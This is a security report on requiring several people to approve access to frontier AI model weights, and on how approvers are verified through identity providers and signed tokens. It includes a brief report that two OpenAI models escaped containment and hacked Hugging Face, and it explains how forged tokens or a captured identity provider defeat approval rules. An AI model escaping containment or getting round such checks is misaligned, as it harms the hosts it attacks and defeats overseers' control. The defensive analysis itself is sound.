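# Requiring several people to approve access to AI model weights, and verifying those people through independent systems

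## How an approval to use model weights is made and checked

Multi-party authorization is a security rule that lets a computer system carry out a sensitive action only after a set number of people other than the requester have approved it. AI developers apply it to the weights of their frontier models (the most capable models of the day). The aim is to stop an employee acting alone, or an outsider who has taken over one employee's account, from copying the weights. The rule's strength depends on how the computers determine who approved a request, and on what happens to the weights file if nobody did.

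### What the weights are, and what a thief can do with them

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they hold what the model has learned. The US research organization RAND (2024) put the size of a frontier model's weights in the terabytes and cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Building such a model without stealing it requires computing power, training data and algorithmic improvements. A thief who has the weights needs only the architecture, which is the layout the numbers fit into, and enough computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per roughly 750 words. The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights.

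Many of the developer's safeguards run on its servers, separately from the weights. When a customer uses a hosted model, filters on those servers can block the request, logs record it, and staff can close the account. None of these safeguards apply when a thief runs a stolen copy on their own machines. The weights do include the refusals that the developer trained into the model, but whoever holds the weights can train the model further until the refusals weaken.

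An incident in July 2026 shows what a legitimate user can gain by running a model directly instead of through a provider. After two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts a large library of AI software, the company used a model on its own machines to deal with the breach, as TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) reported. Elcomsoft's *An AI agent broke into Hugging Face* explains that Hugging Face had first sent its evidence, which included working attack code, to commercial hosted models, but the providers' guardrails blocked the requests. It then got its answers from GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone may download. The comparison isn't clean, because GLM-5.2 may simply refuse less than the hosted models. But Hugging Face was running GLM-5.2 itself, so no provider could block its requests, and the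 same would be true for a thief running a stolen model.

A developer cannot retrieve a leaked copy of a model's weights. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly. Approval therefore has to come before the weights are released, because reviewing the logs afterward is too late to prevent a leak.

Three operations matter in practice:

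- Reading means that a program loads the weights into memory. The servers that answer customers do this whenever they start.
- Copying writes the same numbers to a second place, where the second place's permissions apply.
- Moving is copying followed by deletion of the original. For the defender it carries the same risk as copying.

A program that can read every byte of the weights can usually write them somewhere else, so a rule that restricts only the "copy" command and leaves general read access open protects the weights very little. RAND points out that most uses of a model do not need free read access to the full weights. Staff can send the model questions through a restricted interface without ever receiving the file.

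### Who is asking, and what that person may do

Access control involves two decisions that are easy to confuse, authentication and authorization. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues on how Google limits its own engineers' access, defines authentication as "verifying the identity of a user or process". Authorization is the decision whether to permit a particular request from a party whose identity the system has already verified. For example, once the system has verified that a request comes from a certain engineer, it must still decide whether that engineer may copy a particular checkpoint (a saved snapshot of the weights) to a particular cluster of machines that day. A component called the enforcement point then carries out the decision by releasing or withholding the weights, or the key that decrypts them.

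Under multi-party authorization, the decision to grant access depends on other people, whose identities must also be verified. An ordinary permission check authenticates one person. A rule that requires two approvals authenticates three, the requester and both approvers, and is only as good as the weakest of those checks.

Requiring more than one person to approve an action is older than computing, and the terms for it differ in what they require. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the control catalogue of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes dual authorization, "also known as two-person control", in which a command runs only if two authorized individuals approve it. NIST's glossary entry for *two-person control* gives a stricter definition of military origin, which requires at least two people to keep the material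 under continuous watch, each able to spot an incorrect procedure. That ability matters because a second person who cannot tell a right request from a wrong one adds little protection.

Neither text specifies whether the requester counts as one of the two people. *Frontier Model Security* (2023), by Claude developer Anthropic, recommends "two-party control" in which the requester does count. An employee asks one coworker for time-limited access and gives a business reason. This takes one approval, whereas a rule requiring two approvals involves three people, the requester and two approvers.

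In an m-of-n quorum, m is the number of approvals required and n is the number of people entitled to give one, so a request can still be approved when up to n − m of them are unavailable. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a general approval service that works this way. AWS requires at least three approvers in a team and a threshold of at least two approvals, and it advises customers to set the threshold below the size of the team.

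Separation of duties often appears alongside the two-person rule, but instead of putting several people on the same decision, it gives them different jobs so that nobody holds enough of them to do harm alone. NIST's example is that staff who administer access controls should not also administer the audit records. For model weights, the person who edits the list of approvers should likewise not be free to fill it with friends. AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?* describes a system in which an administrator creates and manages the approval team but needs the team's approval to change it.

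### One request from start to finish

Suppose an engineer wants to copy a checkpoint from the cluster that trained it to a second cluster, where another team will test it. The developer requires approval from any two of five named colleagues. Like most companies, it uses single sign-on, so employees log in once, through an identity provider, to use many systems. The identity provider checks who each user is and confirms it to those systems.

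1. The engineer opens the approval service, the software that receives requests and collects approvals. The service does not check passwords. It redirects the browser to the identity provider, where the engineer types a password and touches a hardware security key. The identity provider issues a signed token, a short digital statement of who has logged in, and the browser carries it back. The system trusted here is the identity provider, together with the engineer's laptop.
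2. The approval service looks up whether this engineer may ask for such a copy at all. If so, it records the checkpoint, the destination and the reason. It trusts the permission records, and so everyone who can edit them.
3. The service notifies the five approvers by email or chat. It trusts its own list of who they are. The messaging system matters less, because a false message approves nothing by itself, though it could lead an approver to a fake page.
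4. Two approvers follow the link and sign in. The approval service sends each of them to the identity provider, and each comes back with a signed token. The trusted system is again the identity provider, now for both approvers.
5. Each approver reads the request and clicks "approve". They trust their own devices, and the approval service's web page, to show them the request that the service will in fact pass on.
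6. The approval service counts. It checks that the two approvals came from different accounts, that both accounts are on the list and that neither belongs to the requester. Then it reports the result to the storage system. Storage has not seen the approvers or their tokens, so it trusts the approval service completely.
7. The storage system, which is the enforcement point, checks the report and releases the file to the second cluster. The developer trusts the storage software and its administrators, who may be able to copy the file with no report at all.

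Commercial products work in much the same way. In Amazon's service, approvers read and answer requests in a portal that, according to AWS, is an application attached to the customer's instance of IAM Identity Center, Amazon's single sign-on product. The service identifies each approver by their user ID in Identity Center. For step 2, it requires approval in addition to the requester's ordinary permissions. According to AWS's *How Multi-party approval works*, the workflow starts only if the requester already has permission for the operation, and the operation runs only if the requester still has that permission once the approvals are in.

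### What a signed token proves

In steps 1 and 4 the approval service never handled a password or a security key, which is normal for single sign-on. NIST defines federation, the general technique behind single sign-on, as authenticating a user to an application without the application directly verifying the user's credentials. NIST's *Common Federation Requirements* lists what the application must take on trust instead, including that the identity provider authenticated the person. In return, the company gets easier logins for staff and one central place to manage login and access rules, according to the draft NIST report *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025).

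A token is a small piece of text. It names the user, the identity provider that issued it, the application it is meant for and the time at which it expires, and it may also state how the user logged in. To stop anyone else from writing such a text, the identity provider adds a digital signature. In the usual scheme it holds two mathematically linked keys: a private signing key, which it keeps secret, and a public verification key, which it gives to every application. If m is the text of the token, the two operations are:

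signature = Sign(private key, m)

Verify(public key, m, signature) = valid or invalid

The second line is the application's only check of the token's origin. Its inputs are the text, the signature and the public key, and it uses nothing from the login itself, such as the password or the touch on the security key. A valid result means that somebody who could use the private key signed this text, and that nobody has altered it since. From this, the application infers that the identity provider signed the text because the right person had just logged in.

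If an attacker steals the private key, they can write a statement that the fourth approver logged in at 14:02 with a hardware security key, sign it and send it to the approval service. The signature passes verification because it was made with the real private key, even though the fourth approver's security key was never used. The attackers in the SolarWinds espionage campaign, discovered in December 2020, forged login statements in this way to bypass multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password.

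Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend that tokens last no more than an hour. This limits what a thief can do with one stolen token, but a thief who has the signing key can keep signing new ones. Galluzzo told Fierce Network, in *Identity token management is critical for CSPs in the AI era*, that a compromised signing key makes attacks "much, much more challenging" to detect, because the tokens it signs look legitimate.

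An attacker who controls the identity provider can reset an approver's credentials and log in as that approver without stealing the key. The provider then issues a genuine token to the attacker.

Besides checking a token's signature, an application can fetch each token directly from the identity provider instead of accepting it from the user's browser. Galluzzo and Regenscheid note that this may help it catch forged tokens. This helps against an attacker who has stolen a signing key, but not against one who operates the provider and can make it confirm any token. The application can also stop relying on the provider's login altogether by verifying a security key that each user has registered with the application. Galluzzo and Regenscheid expect few systems to do this because it inconveniences users, but they consider it workable for specific high-risk resources. Frontier weights seem like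 a reasonable candidate.

### Counting what an attacker must defeat

The engineer's request needed two people to agree, but the seven steps give an attacker easier options than deceiving, bribing or coercing two people. An attacker could break into two approvers' laptops, which may take less than twice the work of breaking into one. Barrett and colleagues warn that all the parties in a large organization tend to use the same centrally managed workstations, so an attacker who can compromise one can often compromise several. An attacker who controls the identity provider can produce both approvals at once, and could produce five just as easily. An attacker who controls the approval service doesn't need any approvals, because the service can report two that never happened.

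A designer can do this count for any system by listing every combination of people, devices, servers and administrators whose capture would produce the required approvals, then finding the smallest. In the example, the smallest combination has one member, however many approvals the policy requires. A smaller combination is not always easier to capture, since a single well-guarded server may be harder to compromise than two careless colleagues. But raising the quorum from two to three does not hinder an attacker who can produce every approval from one place.

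In February 2026, Amazon added a step to the AWS approval service (AWS, 2026). Approvers must now also enter a six-digit code when they vote, which arrives by email and works for ten minutes. The stated purpose is to stop administrators of Identity Center from impersonating approvers, for example by resetting their credentials. But if the same login system opens both the approval portal and the approvers' email, whoever controls that system can read the codes too. An attacker would then still need to defeat only one system to obtain two approvals. The strength of any such rule therefore depends on how many separate things an attacker must defeat to obtain the approvals it requires.

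## What weight-security proposals require

Published rules for protecting model weights usually state how many people must approve an action, but rarely how many separate systems an attacker would have to defeat to fake those approvals. The rules also differ on which actions need approval and which attackers they are meant to stop.

### A rule with a blank in it

The most general version is AC-3(2), the dual authorization control in NIST's catalogue. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) reprints the control, which requires an organization to enforce dual authorization for privileged commands or other actions that the organization specifies itself. A company could satisfy this wording by requiring two people to approve deleting a backup, even if it let one person copy the weights.

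NIST advises organizations to consider rotating the duty among staff, so that two people have less chance to collude. It also advises them to consider the risk of waiting for a second person when public or environmental safety needs an immediate response. AC-3(2) does not specify how the system checks who the two people are, because the catalogue covers logins under other controls. A company can therefore adopt the two-person rule without checking whether both people log in through the same identity provider.

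### RAND's levels

RAND's report fills in the blank for model weights. It sets out five security levels and defines each by the attackers that a system at that level can probably stop:

- Level 1: amateurs, including experienced hackers who attack at random.
- Level 2: professionals making an opportunistic or moderate effort.
- Level 3: criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees.
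- Level 4: most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups.
- Level 5: most of the handful of operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities.

RAND lists the measures it considers the minimum for each level, and each list includes everything from the levels below. The lists draw on interviews with 32 experts. RAND presents them as rough benchmarks and states that they are not a standard a company could comply with. The experts largely agreed about Levels 1 and 2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought the Level 3 list would hold off any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND considered Level 5 out of reach in 2024.

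Multi-party authorization first appears at Level 3, the first level that has to deal with insiders. RAND's summary lists it among the protections for "sensitive interactions", which include direct access to the weights, code that can access them, and any code or settings that affect the system's security. The wording in the report's Appendix B is narrower and sets out two separate rules.

One RAND rule would require multiple people, including a key executive such as the chief information security officer, to approve each deliberate copy of the full weights, for example for a new data center. The approval would cover a number of copies fixed in advance, and every copy would have to stay inside the access control system. No more than 20 people would be allowed to make copies. RAND does not specify how many approvers "multiple people" means.

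The other rule requires at least two people to approve every update to sensitive code, though RAND does not specify whether the person who wrote the update may be one of them. This rule matters because programs load the weights all day without any employee asking. Someone who can change such a program can make it copy the weights elsewhere without any request reaching an approver. RAND calls it critical that nobody can bypass the rule, and gives three examples of how people might: a "force submit" button, opening the files directly instead of through the standard tools, and existing vulnerabilities.

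Appendix B has no comparable rule requiring approval each time someone reads the weights, because at Level 3 RAND bars everyone, including authorized staff, from reading them directly. Researchers can instead use functions that the security team has certified as hard to abuse, run their own code on a server that releases output only at a very low rate, or work freely on machines cut off from any network. This leaves fewer requests for approvers to judge. The drawback, RAND notes, is that popular software for debugging and interpretability research needs full access and fits none of these arrangements.

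Level 4 requires a delay before any change to the code of the interface around the weights takes effect. RAND suggests at least 24 hours, so that several people can see the change and block it. Without the delay, RAND argues, an attacker who controls several employees' devices could propose a malicious change and supply every required approval overnight. The delay should also help against a captured identity provider, provided that notice of the change reaches someone through a channel the attacker cannot block, and that this person can still stop the change.

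At Level 5, several people must approve anything that leaves the isolated network holding the weights, nobody may work on the system alone, and the company gives up any means of recovering a lost key.

### What counts as an independent layer

RAND also requires two independent security layers at Level 3, four at Level 4 and eight at Level 5. A layer is independent if the security team believes it would hold even when every other layer has failed completely. Reviewers must test each layer separately and count the failure of any one as a failure of the whole system. RAND raises the number at each level because stronger attackers hold more unpublished software vulnerabilities, so the defender should expect some layers to fail without warning.

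RAND does not list which measures count as layers, so a company has to apply the definition itself. For example, it might protect its weights with ordinary permissions, hardware security keys and a rule requiring two approvals. If all three rely on the same identity provider to verify users, an attacker who controls that provider defeats all three, so they count as one layer under RAND's definition.

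A limit on outgoing data can be a second independent control. In RAND's example, a server releases at most 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, copying one terabyte of weights would take 2.5 million hours, or about 285 years. RAND advises assuming that the useful part of a model is at most a tenth of the file's size, and copying a tenth would still take about 28 years. The limit applies whether the approvals are real or forged. It is no longer independent if the staff who can raise it log in through the same identity provider. That may be one reason to prefer the Level 4 version, in which hardware, such as a cable with limited bandwidth, enforces the limit.

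A company could therefore count its approval rule as one layer and its output limit as the other, even if all its approvers share one login system. RAND's requirement gives companies more reason to verify approvers separately, particularly at Levels 4 and 5, where they need four and eight layers respectively, but it does not require them to do so.

### The SL5 draft

Thiergart and colleagues wrote version 0.1 of their draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants AI developers to be able to reach RAND's Level 5 by 2028 or 2029. They credit security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic among the contributors, but note that a credit is not an endorsement. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

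Thiergart and colleagues adopt NIST's sentence on dual authorization and add guidance on which actions it should cover. Companies still choose the actions, but the guidance emphasizes operations that involve protected models or the keys that encrypt them. At least one participant in any operation on weights must be a "custodian", someone who holds the highest of five clearance tiers that the company itself administers. The draft's reason for requiring a second person is that private companies cannot vet their staff well enough to rule out a sophisticated adversary among them.

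The wording requires a custodian to "participate", which a custodian would also do by making the request. Read literally, it would let a custodian make a request and a colleague with a lower clearance approve it. If the custodian is meant to check somebody else's request, a later version should require the custodian to be an approver.

Companies may enforce the multi-person approval rule through an approval workflow or through split-knowledge cryptography, in which no single person holds enough of a key to use it. The two methods give quite different protection because a workflow still leaves the approval service as a single point of failure.

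The draft requires independence in other areas. Data traveling between two sites must pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one supplier's product does not expose the traffic. The specialized chips that run the model must prove their identity to each other without relying on the host computer. The draft has no similar rule for human approvers, and its section on identification and authentication covers only devices. This omission may not be deliberate, since the first version covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, and a separate login for approvers takes far less time. Thiergart and colleagues expect most other controls to come from existing government baselines.

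### Anthropic's rule, from proposal to policy

Anthropic has described its own approval rule in public several times since 2023, and the descriptions differ in scope. In 2023 it proposed two-party control, in which an employee asks one coworker for time-limited access, for all systems used to develop, train, host and deploy frontier models. It argued that even small laboratories could manage this, and that governments could make it a condition of their contracts. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) still shows a plan from October 2024 that it labelled non-binding. That plan would end standing high-privilege access to the weights. Temporary access would require a prompt on a hardware authentication device, a justification and another employee's approval.

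The rule took effect under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections that Anthropic activated in May 2025 when it released its Claude Opus 4 model. By Anthropic's count, the set includes more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how two-party control works. An employee who needs access to weights authenticates with a physical security key, gives a justification and gets authorization from a second person at the time of the request. The access expires automatically.

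This approval covers a period of access, whereas RAND's rule for full copies covers one operation and a stated number of copies. During the approved period, the employee, or malware on the employee's laptop, may be able to do things the second person never considered. What they can do depends on what the temporary permission allows, which Anthropic has not published.

Anthropic claims only that the control makes the compromise of any one user account less likely to expose the weights, which seems right. The same report lists single sign-on among the company's access controls but does not explain whether the second person's approval passes through it. If it does, the claim still holds for one stolen account but not for a compromised identity provider. Anthropic also limits the flow of data out of the environments that hold weights. In 2025 it called this limit preliminary, but it expects the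 limit eventually to make theft very difficult even for an attacker who has otherwise significantly compromised its systems.

Anthropic requires additional reviews for "some changes" to the code repositories that hold weights and security infrastructure. This is looser than RAND's proposal, which calls for two approvers for every sensitive update. Anthropic also uses its model Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. It said it still needs to reduce the exceptions to its controls and the ways around them. These matter because, according to RAND, the approval rule works only if people cannot bypass it.

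Anthropic's current commitment is less specific. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), still listed as the latest on December 2 (Anthropic, 2026), commits the company to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections but warns that "specifics may change". The policy does not name two-party control and requires it only through the reference to ASL-3. Anthropic could replace it with something it judged equally strong and describe the change in one of its periodic risk reports. For future, more capable models, Anthropic has stopped listing required controls because it found that approach too rigid. It prefers to state what a developer should be able to argue about the risk.

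The same policy also makes recommendations for the whole industry that go well beyond ASL-3. Once AI can automate AI research, Anthropic thinks developers will probably need security close to RAND's Level 4. They would also need to prevent even the chief executive and the most privileged engineers from getting around the company's rules on using its models. An approval rule would then have to hold even against an order from the chief executive, which complicates RAND's idea of including an executive among the approvers. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

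### The rules side by side

| Source | Actions covered | Number of people | Attacker assumed | Enforcement | Must separate systems verify the approvers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, AC-3(2) | Whatever the organization lists | Two; unclear whether the requester counts | Insiders | Left to the organization | No |
| RAND, Level 3 | Full copies of the weights; updates to sensitive code | Copies: several, including an executive. Code: at least two | Criminal groups and insiders | Access control system; code review without bypasses | No, but two independent layers overall |
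| RAND, Level 4 | As Level 3 | As Level 3, plus about 24 hours' notice of changes to the interface code | Leading state groups | As Level 3, plus hardware limits on output | No, but four independent layers overall |
| Thiergart and colleagues | Chosen by the company, with emphasis on weights and their keys | Two; for weights, at least one custodian | Top-priority state operations | Split-knowledge cryptography or an approval workflow | No |
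| Anthropic, 2023 | Access to production-critical environments | The requester and one coworker | Advanced attackers and insiders | No standing access; temporary grants | Not mentioned |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Employees' access to weights | The requester and one other person | Mainly non-state groups; insiders without access to weight systems | Automated system; access expires | Not mentioned |

### Why the advice to use single sign-on pulls the other way

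None of these rules requires separate verification of approvers, and one piece of RAND's advice seems to discourage it. RAND recommends single sign-on at Level 1 because each additional way of logging in gives attackers another target. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it, so a company at Level 3 or 4 should still be using single sign-on. But if every approver logs in through one system, anyone who controls that system can supply every approval.

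The advice and the worry are both sound, because they concern different arrangements. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an attacker has a 10 percent chance of defeating any given login system. If a company runs two systems and either one lets an approver in, the attacker needs to defeat only one, and the chance of success rises:

1 − (0.9 × 0.9) = 19 percent

If an approval counts only when both systems confirm it, the attacker must defeat both:

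0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent

RAND's objection to extra logins applies only to the first arrangement, because the second requires an additional check without creating another way in. The 1 percent figure assumes that the two systems fail independently. If one administrator can reset both, or both run on the same laptop, the true figure could be close to 10 percent.

A second system also requires money and attention, and may introduce new flaws if it is badly built. RAND warns companies at Levels 1 and 2 against building their own authentication for this reason. It considers more custom work justified from Level 3 upward, built on well-established infrastructure. A sensible reading is that a developer should keep single sign-on for ordinary work and add a second check for the few actions that release weights.

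### Who is an insider

The ASL-3 standard commits Anthropic to being "highly protected" against most attackers who try to steal model weights. The attackers it covers include organized criminals, corporate espionage teams and some of the company's own employees. Among employees, it covers only basic insiders, whom a footnote defines as those with no standing or temporary access to systems that process weights. It excludes sophisticated insiders, who have standing access or can request temporary access.

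Anyone who can request temporary access to those systems is by definition a sophisticated insider, so the standard does not cover theft by the people whose requests the second person reviews under two-party control. The review still makes theft harder for them, but Anthropic does not promise that it will be enough to stop them.

Anthropic narrowed the scope of ASL-3 security in May 2025, having previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. According to the policy's change log, ASL-3 addresses the danger of large numbers of people using an unguarded model to make weapons, and Anthropic considers this more likely to result from a trick that defeats the model's safeguards than from stolen weights. It also judged that the few employees able to steal a model did not change the risk much.

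The definition became contentious because Anthropic's models also run in data centers belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Habryka argued on the forum LessWrong that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy, which promises protection from corporate espionage teams. In Habryka's view, such a team at a cloud company, with a senior executive's backing, could get almost unlimited physical access to machines running Claude, and a competent team could then extract the weights without much difficulty. Habryka did not call the arrangement reckless, but objected that a written commitment should mean what it appears to mean. Habryka put the chance that any of the three companies would judge such an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6 percent.

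Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that ASL-3 protections extend to all the company's deployment environments, including the cloud. Holden Karnofsky, also at Anthropic, replied that the scenario was out of scope after the May 2025 change, because "insider" naturally includes anyone with authorized access, whoever employs them. He also doubted that executives at these companies would approve such a theft.

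Habryka replied that everyone consulted had taken "insider" to mean Anthropic's own staff. That reading would exclude perhaps 50 to 100 people, while Karnofsky's would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 by Habryka's estimate. Karnofsky disputed the larger figure because he did not believe that thousands of people at the partners had authorized access to weights, and he said "sophisticated insider" was meant to describe people with that authorization. But the footnote refers to access to *systems that process* weights, which is broader, and Karnofsky could not explain the wording. Habryka then pointed out that the narrower meaning brings back the original complaint, because a data center executive without authorization would no longer be an excluded insider, and the promise about espionage teams would therefore apply to that executive.

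The thread did not settle whether the theft is feasible. Another commenter cited Amazon's Nitro servers, which are designed so that Amazon's own staff cannot read customer data, and an outside review by the security firm NCC Group that found no gaps in that claim. Habryka answered that people with unlimited physical access to hardware have a long record of defeating such protections, and that Anthropic's own paper describes safeguards most data centers lack. Habryka seems to have the stronger argument about wording, but the technical risk depends on details of the partners' machines that neither side could discuss in public.

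The designer of an approval rule needs a definition of an insider to know whom to count. Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent controls, including approval before a model is deployed. But a technician who copies the memory of a running server makes no request that an approver could refuse. Karnofsky offered to press for clearer language in the next version of the policy. The current version has dropped the list of covered attackers and the footnote, so it no longer defines an insider.

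## Choosing the actions that need approval and the number of approvers

An approval rule protects the weights only against actions that trigger an approval request, so its designer has to list those actions before deciding how many people must approve them. Almost any developer's list should include reading the raw weights, copying them between clusters, sending them to a partner, releasing a key that decrypts them, changing code that handles them, and changing the approval rules. Automatic loading of the weights for training and serving needs a different kind of approval.

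### What belongs on the list

RAND bars direct reading of the weights at Level 3, but some interpretability researchers need it. A developer can require approval each time these researchers work with the weights on an isolated machine. RAND also caps the number of people with each kind of access, which limits the number of eligible accounts an attacker could steal. It suggests 100 people for running their own code behind an output limit and 50 for using isolated machines, besides the 20 who may make copies.

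A request to copy weights between clusters should name the checkpoint, the destination, the number of copies and the date the permission expires. The same rule should cover backups and temporary copies. RAND warns that security teams lose track of these, including checkpoints left over from training, and cites attackers who exploited backups of user data that Uber kept in a less secure environment. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires large transfers between sites to go on encrypted physical media, so approvers would need to know who carries the drives and who holds the key.

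Sending weights to a partner is harder to undo, because the partner's staff and approval system then control the new copy. RAND's Level 3 bars third-party services from accessing the weights, although it allows storage on cloud machines dedicated to sensitive data. A developer that shares weights more freely should have its approvers decide on a named site and purpose, and find out who could approve further copies there.

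Releasing the decryption key should be listed as a separate action that needs approval, even when nobody has asked to move the weights, because anyone who already has an encrypted copy could then use the model. An output limit that protects the weights may not protect the key, which is much smaller. RAND asks for at least 256-bit encryption from Level 2 upward, and a 256-bit key is 32 bytes. At 400 kilobytes an hour, copying out a terabyte of weights would take centuries, but copying out the key would take less than a third of a second. RAND also notes that many experts think side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from physical traces such as a machine's electricity use, are too slow to steal a whole model, but they can steal a key.

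Changes to code that handles the weights also need approval, as they do under RAND's rule for sensitive code. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes multi-party approval for access to storage that holds weights and for merging code into the branch the company deploys from. Settings should be treated as code, because changing the output location in a configuration file can do as much damage as rewriting the program.

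Barrett and colleagues expect a company's authorization policy to become one of its most security-sensitive configurations. For model weights, that policy includes the list of approvers, how many of them must approve, and how long each permission lasts. The approval service's software should be protected as strongly as the policy, because an attacker who can edit the software doesn't need to change the policy.

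OpenAI's more recent public commitment, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, includes multi-party approval among the access controls on unreleased weights but does not specify which actions require it.

Some actions should not need approval. Google explained in a 2024 description of its production systems that its staff can run certain safe commands alone, such as listing how much computing capacity a service is using, while commands that access or delete data need another person. Google does this to keep the burden on staff low. Limiting approvals also has a security benefit, because people who approve dozens of harmless requests a day will probably read the dangerous one less carefully.

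### Standing approvals for training and serving

People cannot approve every server start or every checkpoint that a training run writes. Google has reported launching more than 4 billion containers (packaged programs) a week on its own machines, or about 6,600 a second. An AI developer loads weights far less often, but still too often for a person to approve each load.

The alternative is a standing approval. The approvers decide once that a particular program may load particular weights in a particular place, and software then checks every load against that decision. The approval should specify:

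- the program, identified by a cryptographic fingerprint of its code, so that an altered version no longer matches
- the checkpoint it may load, or the training run whose checkpoints it may write
- the machines it may run on and the storage it may write to
- the settings it must run with
- the date on which the approval ends

Google (2019) described a working system of this kind, Binary Authorization for Borg. Borg is the software that assigns programs to Google's machines. Each program runs under an identity with certain privileges, such as access to user data. Previously, trusting that identity meant trusting every employee with the authority to use it. Under the newer system, only specific, reviewed code can use the identity's privileges, and nobody can change that code without approval. Google checks each program against the policy for its identity when the program is deployed, and rejects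 any that doesn't match. It keeps checking while the program runs, in case the policy changes.

For weights, this means an engineer who can start programs under the serving system's identity cannot use that identity to run a copying tool. The check depends on the storage system reliably recognizing the program. The strongest designs withhold the decryption key until the hardware has proved what software it is running.

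A legitimate loading program will deliver the weights to an attacker's cluster if its settings give that cluster as the destination, so approval has to cover the settings as well as the program. Google requires peer review of both job configurations and source code for a similar reason.

A standing approval can also require several separate checks before a program may run. Google's example policy requires software to come from a central build system, pass a vulnerability scanner and get sign-off from the engineers who test it. If an attacker takes over the scanner, the other requirements still apply. This protection is lost if one administrator can overrule all the checks.

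Approval rules are hardest to apply to research, because researchers keep changing their code. Google acknowledges that its system can slow down early development and experiments, and it runs some programs without it. Those exceptions are tolerable when the experiments involve no sensitive data, but an experiment on a frontier model often involves the weights themselves. Thiergart and colleagues propose a secure but demanding approach. They would ban interactive coding wherever the weights are and allow only tested and signed code there. Experiments that AI models write and run would take place elsewhere on the network, in confined environments. OpenAI is less strict, arguing that exceptions are sometimes vital for research and that other controls should compensate for them. Each exception then needs its own approval and end date, or the exceptions will become the easiest way to reach the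 weights.

### One command or an open session

Suppose an engineer needs to move a checkpoint. The approvers could allow two hours of shell access to the storage cluster, which would let the engineer run any command. Or they could allow a single command that copies checkpoint 412 to cluster B, once. The engineer may honestly give the same reason for both requests, but the risks are very different.

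The session has the same weakness as Anthropic's timed access, because the approvers cannot know what will happen during it. The time limit helps little, because a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can carry a terabyte in about 13 minutes if nothing else restricts it. With the single command, an attacker who has taken over the engineer's laptop can make only the copy that the approvers approved, provided the system enforces the exact terms of the approval.

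Barrett and colleagues make this argument for administrative systems in general. Companies often require approval for a broad grant, such as joining a group that can reach production machines. Barrett and colleagues write that the approver can be much more confident about "precisely what they are authorizing" when the approval covers an action on a small interface.

Narrow commands also leave better records, because the log of each command shows the checkpoint, the destination and the time. If the log shows only that someone opened a session, an auditor can learn almost nothing about what they did. Sessions can be recorded, but Barrett and colleagues warn that a knowledgeable insider can easily get around many of the recording tools, and that even a complete transcript can be hard to read.

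Google has reorganized its own access along these lines. Teams with predictable tasks get small purpose-built interfaces, which Google prefers because they are the safest and easiest to audit. Teams that can't predict what they will need send their commands through a proxy, a program that checks each command and can request another employee's approval. Only a few teams that work on low-level infrastructure keep shell access, and they normally need someone else's authorization to use it. Google also grants temporary membership in privileged roles, typically for less than a day, but it reports that the proxies have largely eliminated the need for this.

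The approval systems the AI companies describe are closer to the session model. OpenAI and Anthropic both grant access to a sensitive resource for a set period. OpenAI also uses a language model to suggest narrower roles to employees, so that they don't request broad ones out of convenience. Narrower roles should reduce what each grant allows, but a narrow role that lets someone read a whole storage account still lets them copy everything in it.

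Even a narrow command can leak a model's weights. RAND gives the example of a function that returns a single weight. Anyone who can call it often enough can collect the entire model. A function that runs the model with any loss function (the formula that scores its output) and returns the result can also leak the weights. Thiergart and colleagues note that current AI chip designs cannot stop an attacker from combining individually authorized operations to extract data. An approval therefore has to limit how many times a command may run, or how much data it may return in total.

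Such limits should apply to everyone's combined output. One of RAND's examples gives each approved researcher 1 gigabyte of output a month and caps the number of accounts at 50. An attacker with one stolen account would need more than 80 years to extract a terabyte. But an attacker who controlled all 50, for instance by compromising the identity provider, could take 50 gigabytes a month. RAND assumes that a tenth of the file may be enough, so this attacker could take enough of a terabyte model in two months. RAND also suggests limiting total output to less than 1 percent of the weights a year, which would stop this attack. A developer should therefore enforce the total limit even when individual researchers have quota left.

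### The arithmetic of a quorum

Adding approvers makes an attack harder only up to a point, which a short calculation can find. Suppose an attacker can already submit a request, as a dishonest employee could, and the request needs approval from m of n people. Let p be the chance that the attacker compromises any given approver over some period, such as a year, and q the chance that the attacker takes control of the identity provider that all the approvers use.

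The attacker can win in two ways. With probability q they capture the identity provider and can log in as every approver. Otherwise, with probability 1 − q, they have to compromise at least m people separately. Together:

attacker's chance = q + (1 − q) × P(at least m of n)

If each of n approvers is compromised independently with probability p, the chance that exactly k of them are compromised is C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. Summing this from k = m to k = n gives P(at least m of n).

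Take p = 5 percent, q = 2 percent and five approvers. These values are illustrative. The chance that no approver falls is 0.95⁵, or 77.4 percent, and the chance that exactly one falls is 5 × 0.05 × 0.95⁴, or 20.4 percent. That leaves about 2.3 percent for two or more. Under a 2-of-5 rule the attacker's chance is:

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0226 = 4.2 percent

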